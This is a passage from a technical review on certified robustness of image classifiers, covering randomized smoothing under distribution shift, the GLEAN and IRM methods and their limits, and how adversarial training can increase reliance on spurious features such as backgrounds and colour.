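With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the top class keeps a probability of at least 91% under a perturbation of length 0.25, and at least 63% under one of length 0.5. It keeps its majority under any perturbation shorter than 0.58. For a linear two-class model, some perturbations reach these lower bounds exactly. Smoothing doesn't change such a model's predictions, and the certified radius equals the input's distance to the decision boundary.

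Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A because it can't be computed exactly for a deep network. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common predicted class and another 100,000 to count how often the network predicts it. They then put a lower confidence bound on p_A into the formula, so that the procedure returns an invalid certificate at most 0.1% of the time. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Even when the network predicts that class for all 100,000 copies, the bound stays slightly below 1, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 0.46 at σ = 0.12.

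Large certified radii also require a network that classifies noisy images well, so developers usually add the same noise during training. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a smoothed classifier with 67% accuracy on unperturbed images and certified 49% of test images as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5.

### Valid certificates for wrong answers

The theorem assumes nothing about the network or its training data, and it does not depend on an image's correct label or source. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property, because it lets smoothing work with any classifier. A certificate therefore remains valid when the domain changes, but it guarantees only an unchanged prediction, which may be wrong.

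A detector that subtracts total green from total red shows the consequence on the coloured digits, which have 392 numbers per image. A red 7 with forty fully inked pixels scores 40 and a green one scores −40, so both are 40/√392 = 2.02 from the boundary. At σ = 0.25 the noise typically changes the score by about 5, so practically all noisy copies get the same answer as the original, and the procedure returns its maximum radius of 0.95 for both digits. It certifies the red 7 as "high" and the green 7 as "low". Both certificates are valid, but the second is for a wrong answer, because 7 is a high digit. The same happens in the linear margin example, where the weights (1, 2) have a certified radius of 1.34 around their wrong answer after the reversal.

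An operator who receives unlabelled images from the new domain could not tell from these numbers that the colour detector's accuracy has collapsed, because its radii are as large as before. A larger radius would not help either. Covering the ℓ2 distance of 8.9 between a red and a green version of this digit would require a σ of at least 2.3, more than twice the range of a pixel value.

*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, describes smoothing certificates as guarantees of invariance under additive perturbations. Only the measures that researchers use to summarise a test set take correctness into account. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of images with a correct prediction and a certified radius of at least r. The average certified radius is the mean radius over all test images, with wrong predictions counted as zero. Both measures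 need labels, and both can fall in a new domain while every certificate remains valid.

### Certificates under fog and blur

Researchers first measured such a fall for image corruptions, which change how images look without reversing any correlation. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, 2021) trained smoothed classifiers on clean images and certified them on versions with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. For standard training with Gaussian noise, the average certified radius fell from 0.461 to 0.363 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.600 to 0.256 on ImageNet.

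The loss depended on how finely the corruption varied across the image. On ImageNet, the average radius was 0.385 for fine-grained corruptions such as noise and pixelation, but 0.155 for smooth ones such as fog, frost and brightness changes. Sun, Mehra and colleagues attribute this to the noise used in training. Most of the variation in natural images is smooth, whereas Gaussian noise has equal strength at every scale, so a network trained on it learns mainly to ignore fine detail. By the same reasoning, training with noise should do little to reduce a network's dependence on a digit's colour or a green background, which are also smooth over large areas.

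FourierMix, the proposed remedy, varies the training images at all scales and adds a term that rewards consistent predictions across the variants. It raised the average certified radius on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.363 to 0.460. Most of this gain seems to come from consistency, because training with a similar term and only Gaussian noise reached 0.439. On ImageNet the two methods differed negligibly, at 0.397 and 0.395. Since the corruptions have no systematic relation to the labels, these experiments do not show what happens when a shortcut reverses.

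### Smoothing defences on reversed correlations

Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, tested certified robustness under a reversed correlation. They used Colored MNIST with its original settings, in which colour agrees with the label for 80% and 90% of images in the two training sets but only 10% at test. A smoothed classifier at σ = 0.25 had a test accuracy of 21.01% and an average certified radius of 0.07, compared with 72.03% and 0.37 on plain MNIST, without colour. An accuracy of 72% would be very poor for ordinary digits, so the plain version probably kept the label noise, which limits accuracy to about 75%.

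Qiao and colleagues give two reasons for the shorter average radius. A wrong prediction counts as a radius of zero, and a correct one can become less confident when colour and shape indicate different classes. Their figures do not separate the two effects. In a later table, noise training on the same data at the same σ gives an average radius of 0.0744 but only 11.7% accuracy, so the 21.01% may come from another training run or from images without noise.

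They then compared four existing smoothing defences with their own method, GLEAN, which is designed to remove the shortcut before certification. Gaussian is plain noise training. MACER adds a term that enlarges the certified radius, SmoothAdv adds adversarial training, and Consistency penalises predictions that vary from one noisy copy to the next.

The experiments also use two datasets of photographs and drawings, built with the same kind of reversal as the coloured digits. On CelebA, the label is smiling and the shortcut is blond hair. In the training domains, 90% and 80% of smiling faces are not blond, and the same shares of unsmiling faces are blond. In the test domain, 90% of smiling faces are blond. On DomainNet, the classifier distinguishes animals from vehicles, and the shortcut is drawing style. In training, most animals are clip art and most vehicles are sketches, and the test set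 reverses this. The certified accuracies below are for σ = 0.12.

| Set | Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.45 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Gaussian | 18.1% | 8.6% | 6.0% | 0.046 |
| Colored MNIST | MACER | 23.6% | 8.8% | 1.9% | 0.048 |
| Colored MNIST | SmoothAdv | 27.2% | 8.5% | 1.3% | 0.052 |
| Colored MNIST | Consistency | 12.1% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 0.049 |
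| Colored MNIST | GLEAN | 64.3% | 53.2% | 38.6% | 0.247 |
| CelebA | Gaussian | 31% | 26% | 17% | 0.122 |
| CelebA | MACER | 21% | 10% | 6% | 0.053 |
| CelebA | SmoothAdv | 25% | 11% | 5% | 0.062 |
| CelebA | Consistency | 24% | 21% | 20% | 0.099 |
| CelebA | GLEAN | 62% | 51% | 38% | 0.233 |
| DomainNet | Gaussian | 33% | 25% | 19% | 0.122 |
| DomainNet | MACER | 28% | 28% | 27% | 0.127 |
| DomainNet | SmoothAdv | 27% | 24% | 18% | 0.110 |
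| DomainNet | Consistency | 27% | 27% | 27% | 0.123 |
| DomainNet | GLEAN | 63% | 43% | 23% | 0.209 |

All three tasks have two equally sized classes, so guessing would be right half the time. Every existing defence did worse than that at every radius, which shows how strongly they relied on the shortcut.

On the coloured digits, the certified accuracy of the Consistency model hardly depends on the radius and stays near 10%, the share of test images in which colour still agrees with the label. A model that follows colour alone would be right on those images. If it also certified them at the maximum radius, its average radius would be about 0.046 at σ = 0.12 and 0.095 at σ = 0.25, close to the reported 0.049 and 0.100. Such a model would be wrong about nearly all of the other 90% of images, with equally large radii. The match suggests that the Consistency model behaves this way, but this is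 an inference from the table, since Qiao and colleagues do not report radii for wrong predictions.

SmoothAdv, by contrast, classifies 27.2% of the coloured digits correctly, so shape must influence some of its answers, but almost none of these correct predictions are certified at a radius of 0.45. Its average certified radius is still nearly the same as Consistency's, because a few correct predictions with large radii can produce the same average as many with small radii.

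### What the average radius hides

Qiao and colleagues prefer the average radius to certified accuracy because certified accuracy can rank two models differently at different radii. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using the average radius. They prove that a classifier that always outputs the same class can reach any average radius if the procedure draws enough noisy copies.

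The measure also favours easy images. One of their examples compares a constant classifier on two balanced classes with a model that is always right and has p_A = 0.9 on every image. At σ = 1 with 50 noisy copies, the constant classifier has the higher average, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 copies the other model has the higher average, and with 200 the constant classifier does again. They recommend reporting how p_A is distributed over the test set.

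This criticism applies to GLEAN. On a balanced two-class test set, a constant classifier is right half the time and always gets the maximum radius. With 100,000 noisy copies, its average radius is about 0.23 at σ = 0.12 and 0.48 at σ = 0.25. At the higher noise level, GLEAN scored 0.41 on the coloured digits, 0.38 on CelebA and 0.27 on DomainNet, all below the constant classifier's 0.48. At the lower level, GLEAN was slightly ahead on the coloured digits, about equal on CelebA and behind on DomainNet.

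GLEAN's certified accuracy at small radii shows that it learned something useful. At σ = 0.25 it classified 66.1% of the coloured digits correctly, not far below the 75% ceiling. But on DomainNet it reached only 53% at that noise level, which is hard to distinguish from guessing on a test set of 200 images. GLEAN does have an advantage over the other defences on the coloured digits and the faces, but the average radius is poor evidence for it.

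### How GLEAN tries to remove the shortcut

GLEAN splits the network into an encoder Ψ, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its code, and a classifier β, which assigns a label to the code. To keep shape in the code and drop colour, GLEAN uses invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the training method for which Arjovsky and colleagues created Colored MNIST.

IRM looks for a code on which one and the same classifier is optimal in all training domains. Checking this directly would require a new optimisation for every candidate encoder, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty, in a version known as IRMv1:

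$$\min_{\beta,\Psi}\;\sum_{d}\Big[R^d(\beta\circ\Psi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R^d\big(w\cdot(\beta\circ\Psi)\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

R^d is the average loss in training domain d, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model's output is multiplied by w, which is fixed at 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to w shows whether the loss in domain d would fall if the model became more or less confident there.

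For a model that uses only colour, the best output after pooling the two training domains is 1.73, the log-odds of 85%. The best output is 1.39 in the domain with 80% agreement and 2.20 in the domain with 90% agreement, so the loss would fall if w dropped to 0.80 in the first or rose to 1.27 in the second. Both gradients are therefore nonzero, and the model incurs a penalty. A model that uses only shape has a best output of 1.10 in both domains and incurs no penalty. With this method, Arjovsky and colleagues raised accuracy in the reversed test domain from 17.1% to 66.9%, while accuracy in the training domains fell from 87.4% to 70.8%.

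GLEAN then adds Gaussian noise to the code instead of the image, and applies the formula of Cohen and colleagues to the classifier β. This gives a radius in the space of codes. An attacker changes pixels, however, so Qiao and colleagues need to know how far a change of pixels can move the code. They restrict the encoder to functions with a known Lipschitz constant L, which satisfy

$$\|\Psi(x)-\Psi(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

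If the certified radius for the code is CR_z, any perturbation of the image with an ℓ2 norm below CR_z/L moves the code by less than CR_z and leaves the prediction unchanged. With L = 10, a code radius of 0.58 would give an image radius of 0.058. GLEAN therefore uses L = 1, which makes the two radii equal. Its linear layers are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and its activation function, GroupSort, only sorts values within small groups.

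The published theorem describes noise on the input, but the proof and the procedure add noise to the code, and the guarantee holds for noise on the code. The noise is unnecessary for the certificate because GLEAN's classifier β is the network's last linear layer, and for a linear two-class model the smoothing radius equals the distance to the boundary. One could calculate this distance directly, without sampling or the cap of 3.8σ.

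### The assumption behind the guarantee across domains

Qiao and colleagues also state a guarantee across domains in their Theorem 1, under which corresponding images from two domains get the same prediction and the same certified radius for their codes. To derive it, they assume that core features relate to labels in the same way in every domain, then treat the code as if it contained exactly those core features.

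The theorem assumes an encoder that gives the same core content the same code in every domain. Images with the same code get the same answer from the classifier, so the difficult part is obtaining such an encoder. A network whose code still contains colour can satisfy the Lipschitz condition and receive valid certificates for each image, yet label a red 7 and a green 7 differently. The condition only ensures that their codes are no farther apart than the images themselves, and that distance is far larger than any radius GLEAN can certify at these noise levels.

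An encoder that sorts the red and green values of each pixel by size would suit the coloured digits. It gives the red and green versions of a 7 the same code, and sorting never increases distances. Whether training finds a similar encoder depends on the IRM penalty, and no theorem in the paper covers that step. Without further assumptions, the guarantee for any particular image is only that small perturbations will not change the prediction, which ordinary smoothing also guarantees.

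### Known failures of IRM

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail when there are too few training domains. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others change from domain to domain. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training domains than dimensions of changing features. Otherwise, its solution relies on the changing features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the right one.

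Two training domains are enough when only one feature changes, such as the colour of a digit. But almost all blond people in CelebA are women, so selecting faces by hair colour also changes the share of women among smiling faces, along with any other features correlated with gender. Two domains may therefore be too few for CelebA, although the linear theory does not apply directly to deep networks.

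Nonlinear models can do even worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and looks almost identical to the ideal one in the training domains, but whose accuracy is close to zero when the correlations reverse. The proof does not show that training usually produces such a predictor.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. With the original probabilities, the practical version of IRM learns the shape-only predictor, and its squared-error loss after the correlation reverses is 0.375, against 0.985 for standard training. The paper then changes the probabilities so that shape disagrees with the label in only 10% of cases, and colour disagrees in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training domains. When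 colour disagrees with the label in 90% of test cases, practical IRM, which is meant to ignore colour, has the highest loss at 0.38, compared with 0.28 for standard training and 0.18 for the ideal invariant predictor.

All three predictors in this second case still choose the class that shape indicates, and differ only in confidence. When colour contradicts shape, as it usually does after the reversal, the ideal predictor has a score of 0.80, standard training 0.45 and practical IRM 0.29. A classifier that failed this way would keep its accuracy but could lose much of its certified radius. GLEAN's test on coloured digits uses the original probabilities, for which the penalty is known to work, so it gives no information about this failure.

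Kamath and colleagues add that IRM is very sensitive to sampling, because a predictor that is invariant for the full distributions may not look invariant in a finite sample. Other experimenters have had trouble reproducing IRM's success on variants of the task. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a coloured MNIST with two colours for each label and two ways of splitting the training data into domains. IRM did no better than standard training with either split, while a greyscale model worked perfectly.

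The broadest comparison is DomainBed, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Xin and colleagues report that IRM and its variants failed to beat standard training in that large controlled experiment. They add that methods that do well under correlation shift tend to do poorly under diversity shift, and vice versa. GLEAN's results all come from deliberately reversed correlations, the case that suits IRM best.

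### How far the GLEAN experiments reach

Qiao and colleagues tested the parts of GLEAN by removing them in turn. Without the IRM penalty, certified accuracy and average radius fell on all three datasets. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, improved results up to about 10,000 on the coloured digits and about 1,000 on CelebA. Without the Lipschitz constraint, results were slightly worse on the coloured digits and worse on CelebA, but better on DomainNet. Qiao and colleagues explain that the constraint limits what a network can learn, which harms results more on complex images.

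That last comparison is difficult to interpret because the two versions do not offer the same guarantee. Without a known Lipschitz constant, a radius for the code implies no particular radius for the image. Dropping the constraint on DomainNet may improve the measured accuracy, but it leaves no proof of robustness to pixel changes.

The comparison with the four other defences has a similar gap. GLEAN's penalty uses information about which training domain each image came from, and the other defences do not. The experiment therefore shows that this information helps, which earlier work on IRM had already found for clean accuracy. It does not show whether GLEAN's encoder is better than the simpler combination of IRM training and ordinary smoothing of the image, because the experiment did not include that combination.

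The networks were also small, with three layers for the digits and four for the other sets, on images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each DomainNet training domain had 1,000 images. The accuracies for CelebA and DomainNet are all whole percentages, which suggests that Qiao and colleagues certified only 100 images from each. With so few, chance could shift a result of 60% by nearly ten points in either direction. Chance is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap between GLEAN and the next best defence on DomainNet at σ = 0.12, but it could explain small differences.

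At σ = 0.25, the ranking on DomainNet depends on the radius. GLEAN leads at radius 0, with 53% certified accuracy against 33%, but at radius 0.90 it falls to 13%, while MACER and Consistency have 24%. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the other defences do better at large radii because they give up accuracy at small ones. The researchers also attribute the weaker DomainNet results to complex backgrounds, but the experiment varied drawing style without controlling the background, so it cannot show how GLEAN would handle an object in an unusual setting, such as a cow on a beach.

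### Later work on smoothing and shifts

More recent papers on smoothing and distribution shift mostly address related problems. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of smoothing that first removes the noise from each copy with a generative model. Because the model misjudges the noise, the cleaned images can differ greatly from the originals, and this difference is the shift in the title. Training the classifier on the most harmful cases raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The shift arises inside the defence, so the result does not concern a new source of images or a reversed shortcut.

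Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, come closer to supplying what GLEAN's theory lacks. They prove an upper bound on the worst average loss over a set of distributions. Their result covers nonlinear relations, while earlier causal methods had such guarantees only for linear ones. They tested their method on synthetic data and single-cell measurements. The guarantee applies to average loss across domains and does not provide a certified radius for an individual image.

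## When adversarial training increases reliance on the shortcut

Theoretical and experimental work has found that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on backgrounds and other shortcuts. This is unexpected under an influential earlier explanation of adversarial examples, which holds that attacks exploit patterns a model should not rely on. If so, training against attacks should remove the model's reliance on those patterns.

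### Fragile features as a cause of adversarial examples

The explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation in an allowed set Δ:

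$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if small perturbations can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. Standard training uses any feature that lowers the loss, robust or not. Adversarial training increases the loss from relying on non-robust features, so Ilyas and colleagues view it as a way to prevent the classifier from learning them.

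One experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that also help to classify unaltered images. CIFAR-10 training images were perturbed slightly so that a standard network assigned each one to a chosen wrong class, and were then relabelled with that class. To a person, the new labels would look wrong. New networks trained on this set still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when all images of a class received the same wrong label, although in that case everything visible in the training images pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify unaltered images.

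Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that non-robust features explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%, but they also identified "adversarial bugs", perturbations that succeed without adding or removing predictive features. To distinguish these bugs from perturbations that do change predictive features, they checked whether a perturbation made for one network also changed the outputs of four copies trained from different random starting points. A perturbation that exploits a flaw in only one network should have little effect on the copies.

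For a standard network on CIFAR-10, such bugs were common among weak attacks and almost absent among stronger ones. At an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, 39.6% of the successful perturbations changed the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Adversarial training protected against bugs and made predictive features harder to manipulate, raising the average ℓ∞ perturbation needed from 0.013 to 0.051. The older explanation therefore still holds for many attacks.

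### Why fragile and spurious features differ

Several papers blame adversarial vulnerability on spurious correlations. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) divides the causes of an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which does not. Content and style are independent in its model, but become correlated once the image is known, because both helped to produce it. A network can then use style to predict the label, and the paper concludes that this reliance is the origin of adversarial vulnerability.

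*Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) also argues that attackers exploit spurious correlations. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) lists backgrounds, colours and camera angles as possible sources of these correlations. On this view, a successful defence against small perturbations should also make a classifier less dependent on backgrounds and colours.

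A non-robust feature is one that a small perturbation can change, whereas a spurious feature is one whose relation to the label can change between domains. A feature can have either property without the other. The colour of a digit is spurious, but recolouring a digit with forty inked pixels changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 8.9. Shape is the core feature, but closing the top of a 4 to make it look like a 9 might take five inked pixels, an ℓ2 distance of 2.2. A defence that favours features that are hard to change could therefore favour colour over shape.

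Real features are often harder to separate than this. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some non-robust features are small patterns entangled with robust ones, while others are dataset artefacts independent of any robust feature. Only the artefacts clearly fit the idea that an attacker exploits something irrelevant to the task.

The experiments with CausalAdv do not show whether defences reduce reliance on shortcuts. The method adds terms to adversarial training that keep the association between style and label under attack close to the one in natural data. For one network on CIFAR-10, *CausalAdv* reports that robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 51.92% to 54.44%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.56% to 80.42%. The tests used only small-perturbation attacks, and none reversed a correlation. A model could also satisfy the added terms while using style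 exactly as it does on the natural training data.

Even the theory of Ilyas and colleagues allows adversarial training to shift weight towards a shortcut. In their model of two Gaussian classes, with average inputs μ and −μ and covariance Σ, the standard classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ. Training against ℓ2 attacks keeps μ but replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

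where λ falls as the attack budget grows. Suppose μ is 1 for the core feature and 2 for the spurious one, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The standard classifier gives the core feature 50 times as much weight because it is so precise. With λ = 10, the ratio is only about 4.3. The ℓ2 attack makes precision less valuable, because it can shift a precise feature as easily as a noisy one, and so distance between the classes counts for more.

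### The loss of a linear model under attack

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this effect with core and spurious features explicitly separated. Their model predicts a number instead of a class. The inputs X follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the target is

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle+W$$

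where W is independent noise with variance σ_w². The true weights θ^opt are zero for every spurious feature. A spurious feature may correlate with the core features, and hence with Y, but adds no information once the core features are known. With enough data, standard training would recover θ^opt and ignore the spurious features altogether.

Now let an attacker add δ to the input, with an ℓp norm of at most ε. For a model with weights θ, this changes the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩. The largest possible change is ε times another norm of the weights, the dual norm ‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An attacker who pushes the prediction in the direction of its existing error therefore turns an absolute error of |Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| into

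$$|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$$

Squaring this gives three terms, which have to be averaged over the data. The error without an attack is normally distributed, with variance

$$\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})^{\!\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})+\sigma_w^2$$

and the average absolute value of such an error is c₁σ_θ, with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The adversarial loss is then

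$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2c_1\varepsilon\,\sigma_\theta\|\theta\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The other two grow with the dual norm of the weights, so adversarial training will result in a less accurate predictor if its weights are small enough in that norm. Moayeri and colleagues prove that the loss is convex in θ, so a numerical search can reliably find its minimum. The weights that minimise the loss generally differ from θ^opt and can be nonzero for spurious features.

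### Why the weight spreads

The dual norm reflects how an attacker would divide the perturbation among the features. An ℓ1 attacker puts all of it on the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the penalty depends only on that weight. An ℓ2 attacker divides it in proportion to the weights, so the penalty depends on their ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every feature by ε, so the penalty depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm.

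Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in the training data. Linear models with weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then make identical predictions and have the same ordinary loss. The ℓ2 norms of their weights are 1 and 0.71, so an ℓ2 attacker can do less damage to the model that uses both features. The advantage is larger against an ℓ1 attacker, because the damage then depends on the largest weight, which falls from 1 to 0.5. Spreading the weight does not help against an ℓ∞ attacker, because the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 1 in both cases.

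Moayeri and colleagues describe the ℓ1 and ℓ2 cases as a game. If a model uses only core features, an attacker will concentrate on those, so the model benefits from also using the untouched spurious features. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a model that uses only spurious features, so the model ends up using both. An ℓ∞ attacker can corrupt the spurious features without weakening its attack on the core features, so the model doesn't gain this benefit from using them.

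This result changes when the features have different scales. If the spurious feature is always three times as large as the core feature, a weight of 1 on the core feature alone gives the same prediction as a weight of ⅓ on the spurious feature alone, but the second option has one third the ℓ1 norm. An ℓ∞ attacker who can move each feature by ε can therefore shift the first prediction by ε but the second by only ε/3. The table gives the share of the prediction that comes from the spurious feature when the two features are perfectly correlated and the weights have the smallest dual norm.

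| Attack norm | Spurious feature one third as large | Equally large | Three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| ℓ2 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| ℓ∞ | 0% | any share | 100% |

When the spurious feature reverses, its contribution changes sign, and the prediction becomes wrong if that feature supplied more than 50% of the model's output. Under ℓ2 attacks, the best weights are proportional to the features' scales, as with the weights (1, 2) in the earlier linear margin example, so the model still relies somewhat on the spurious feature even when its scale is small. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model uses only the larger feature.

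### The cost in a new domain

When the core and shortcut features are perfectly correlated, standard training does not favour either one. When the correlation is imperfect, a model loses some accuracy by using the shortcut. Let both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, with a true weight of 1 on the core feature and noise W with a standard deviation of 0.1. For an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, weights of 0.7 on the core feature and 0.25 on the shortcut come close to minimising the adversarial loss. The table compares these with the true weights, before and after the correlation changes to −0.9.

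| Weights (core, spurious) | Squared error, old domain | Adversarial loss, old domain | Squared error, reversed | Adversarial loss, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.340 |
| (0.7, 0.25) | 0.028 | 0.264 | 0.298 | 0.759 |

In the old domain, using the shortcut reduces the adversarial loss by more than a fifth. Shrinking the core weight without using the shortcut would achieve only a small part of this reduction, since the lowest loss with the core feature alone is 0.32. After the reversal, the adversarially trained model has more than twice the adversarial loss of the model trained without attacks. Under an ℓ∞ attack with the same budget, however, the weights (0.7, 0.25) have a loss of 0.379 in the old domain, so training would not favour them over (1, 0).

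Moayeri and colleagues ran similar calculations with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance as the spurious features' share of the sum of squared weights. This share rose with the attack budget for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but for ℓ∞ attacks it rose only after they enlarged the spurious features. For very strong ℓ1 attacks, the share levels off at the proportion of features that are spurious, which would be three fifths here, because the penalty pushes all weights towards the same size. Adding more spurious features therefore increases their share, even if each one is only a weak predictor.

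They then compared a model restricted to core features with one that could use all features, and disturbed the correlations at random instead of reversing them. Without the disturbance, neither model consistently had the lower loss. With it, the model that could use all features was consistently more vulnerable, including under ℓ∞ training when the spurious features were three times as large.

### Tests on twenty adversarially trained networks

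To see whether image classifiers behave the same way, Moayeri and colleagues examined twenty networks adversarially trained on ImageNet. They used ResNet18 and ResNet50, with one network of each size for each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They compared these with a standardly trained network of each size.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, which complicates any comparison. The standard ResNet50 classified 75.80% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 56.13% for the version trained with the largest ℓ2 budget and 54.53% for the one trained with the largest ℓ∞ budget. Moayeri and colleagues therefore measured how much of its ImageNet accuracy each network kept on two other test sets. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to ImageNet photographs, which disturbs objects and backgrounds alike but does not change how they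 are paired. ObjectNet shows household objects in unfamiliar surroundings and positions.

All the networks kept about the same proportion of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller proportion than the standard ones on ObjectNet. This fits the theory, which predicts harm only when a correlation changes. However, ObjectNet changes other things besides backgrounds.

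A second kind of test measured which part of an image each network depended on. The experimenters added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared how much accuracy fell, correcting for each network's general tolerance of noise. They ran this test on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes with outlined objects, and on Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks the core regions of images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On both datasets, training with larger ℓ2 budgets made networks less sensitive to the core region relative to the rest of the image.

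Training against ℓ∞ attacks had this effect on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the scale of the background explains the difference. RIVAL10 has ten very different classes, so turning one class's typical background into another's takes a large change. Many of the 1,000 classes in Salient ImageNet-1M have similar backgrounds, so a small change may be enough. The background would then be a small feature in the theory's sense, and ℓ∞ training should ignore it. This explanation is a conjecture because the experiment did not measure the scale of any background.

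ImageNet-9 tests reliance on backgrounds more directly, through the background gap. This is the fall in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, where the background no longer matches the object's class. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger gap than the standard ones, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did. The ResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its Mixed-Same accuracy when backgrounds were random, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.

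Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed, trained only a new final layer on Waterbirds, and compared accuracy on birds in their usual and opposite surroundings. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger gap than the standard network of the same size. Since training on Waterbirds changed only the final layer, the extra dependence on background must partly reflect the information about birds and backgrounds that the earlier layers already provided.

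Lower overall accuracy might also contribute to these gaps, since a network that recognises objects poorly, for whatever reason, may rely more on the background. If this were the only cause, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks should have similar background gaps, because they lose similar amounts of clean accuracy at corresponding budgets. Their gaps differ, which suggests that lower accuracy isn't the whole explanation. A stricter test would compare each adversarially trained network with a standard network of equal accuracy.

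Results on other architectures were mostly similar. A wider version of ResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than the same model after standard training. Five other architectures, including VGG, DenseNet and MobileNet, also relied more on spurious features after ℓ2 training with a budget of 3. However, some of the wide networks relied less on backgrounds after ℓ∞ training than after standard training. The linear theory explains why ℓ∞ training might ignore a shortcut, but not why it would reduce reliance below the level of standard training.

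### A preserved shortcut can improve robust accuracy

In the same paper, Moayeri and colleagues tested whether a shortcut can make a network more robust as long as the correlation holds. They slightly tinted CIFAR-10 images by raising all values in one colour channel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most images from the first five classes received a red tint and most from the other five a green one, while a minority received the opposite colour. The ratio of majority to minority ranged from 1:1, where colour carried no information about the class, to 19:1.

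The networks were ResNet18s trained with standard rather than adversarial training. When the test images had the same colour correlation, networks trained on datasets with stronger correlations were more accurate, and their advantage was larger under attack. The difference in robust accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times the difference in clean accuracy.

The size of the colour shift helps to explain this. Turning a red shift into a green one requires lowering one channel by 0.25 and raising another by 0.25. Ignoring clipping, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.25, eight times the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and the ℓ2 distance over 1,024 pixels is about 11. An attacker with an ordinary budget cannot remove the cue, so as long as the network relies on it, the attacker can mostly cause confusion only between classes in the same group of five.

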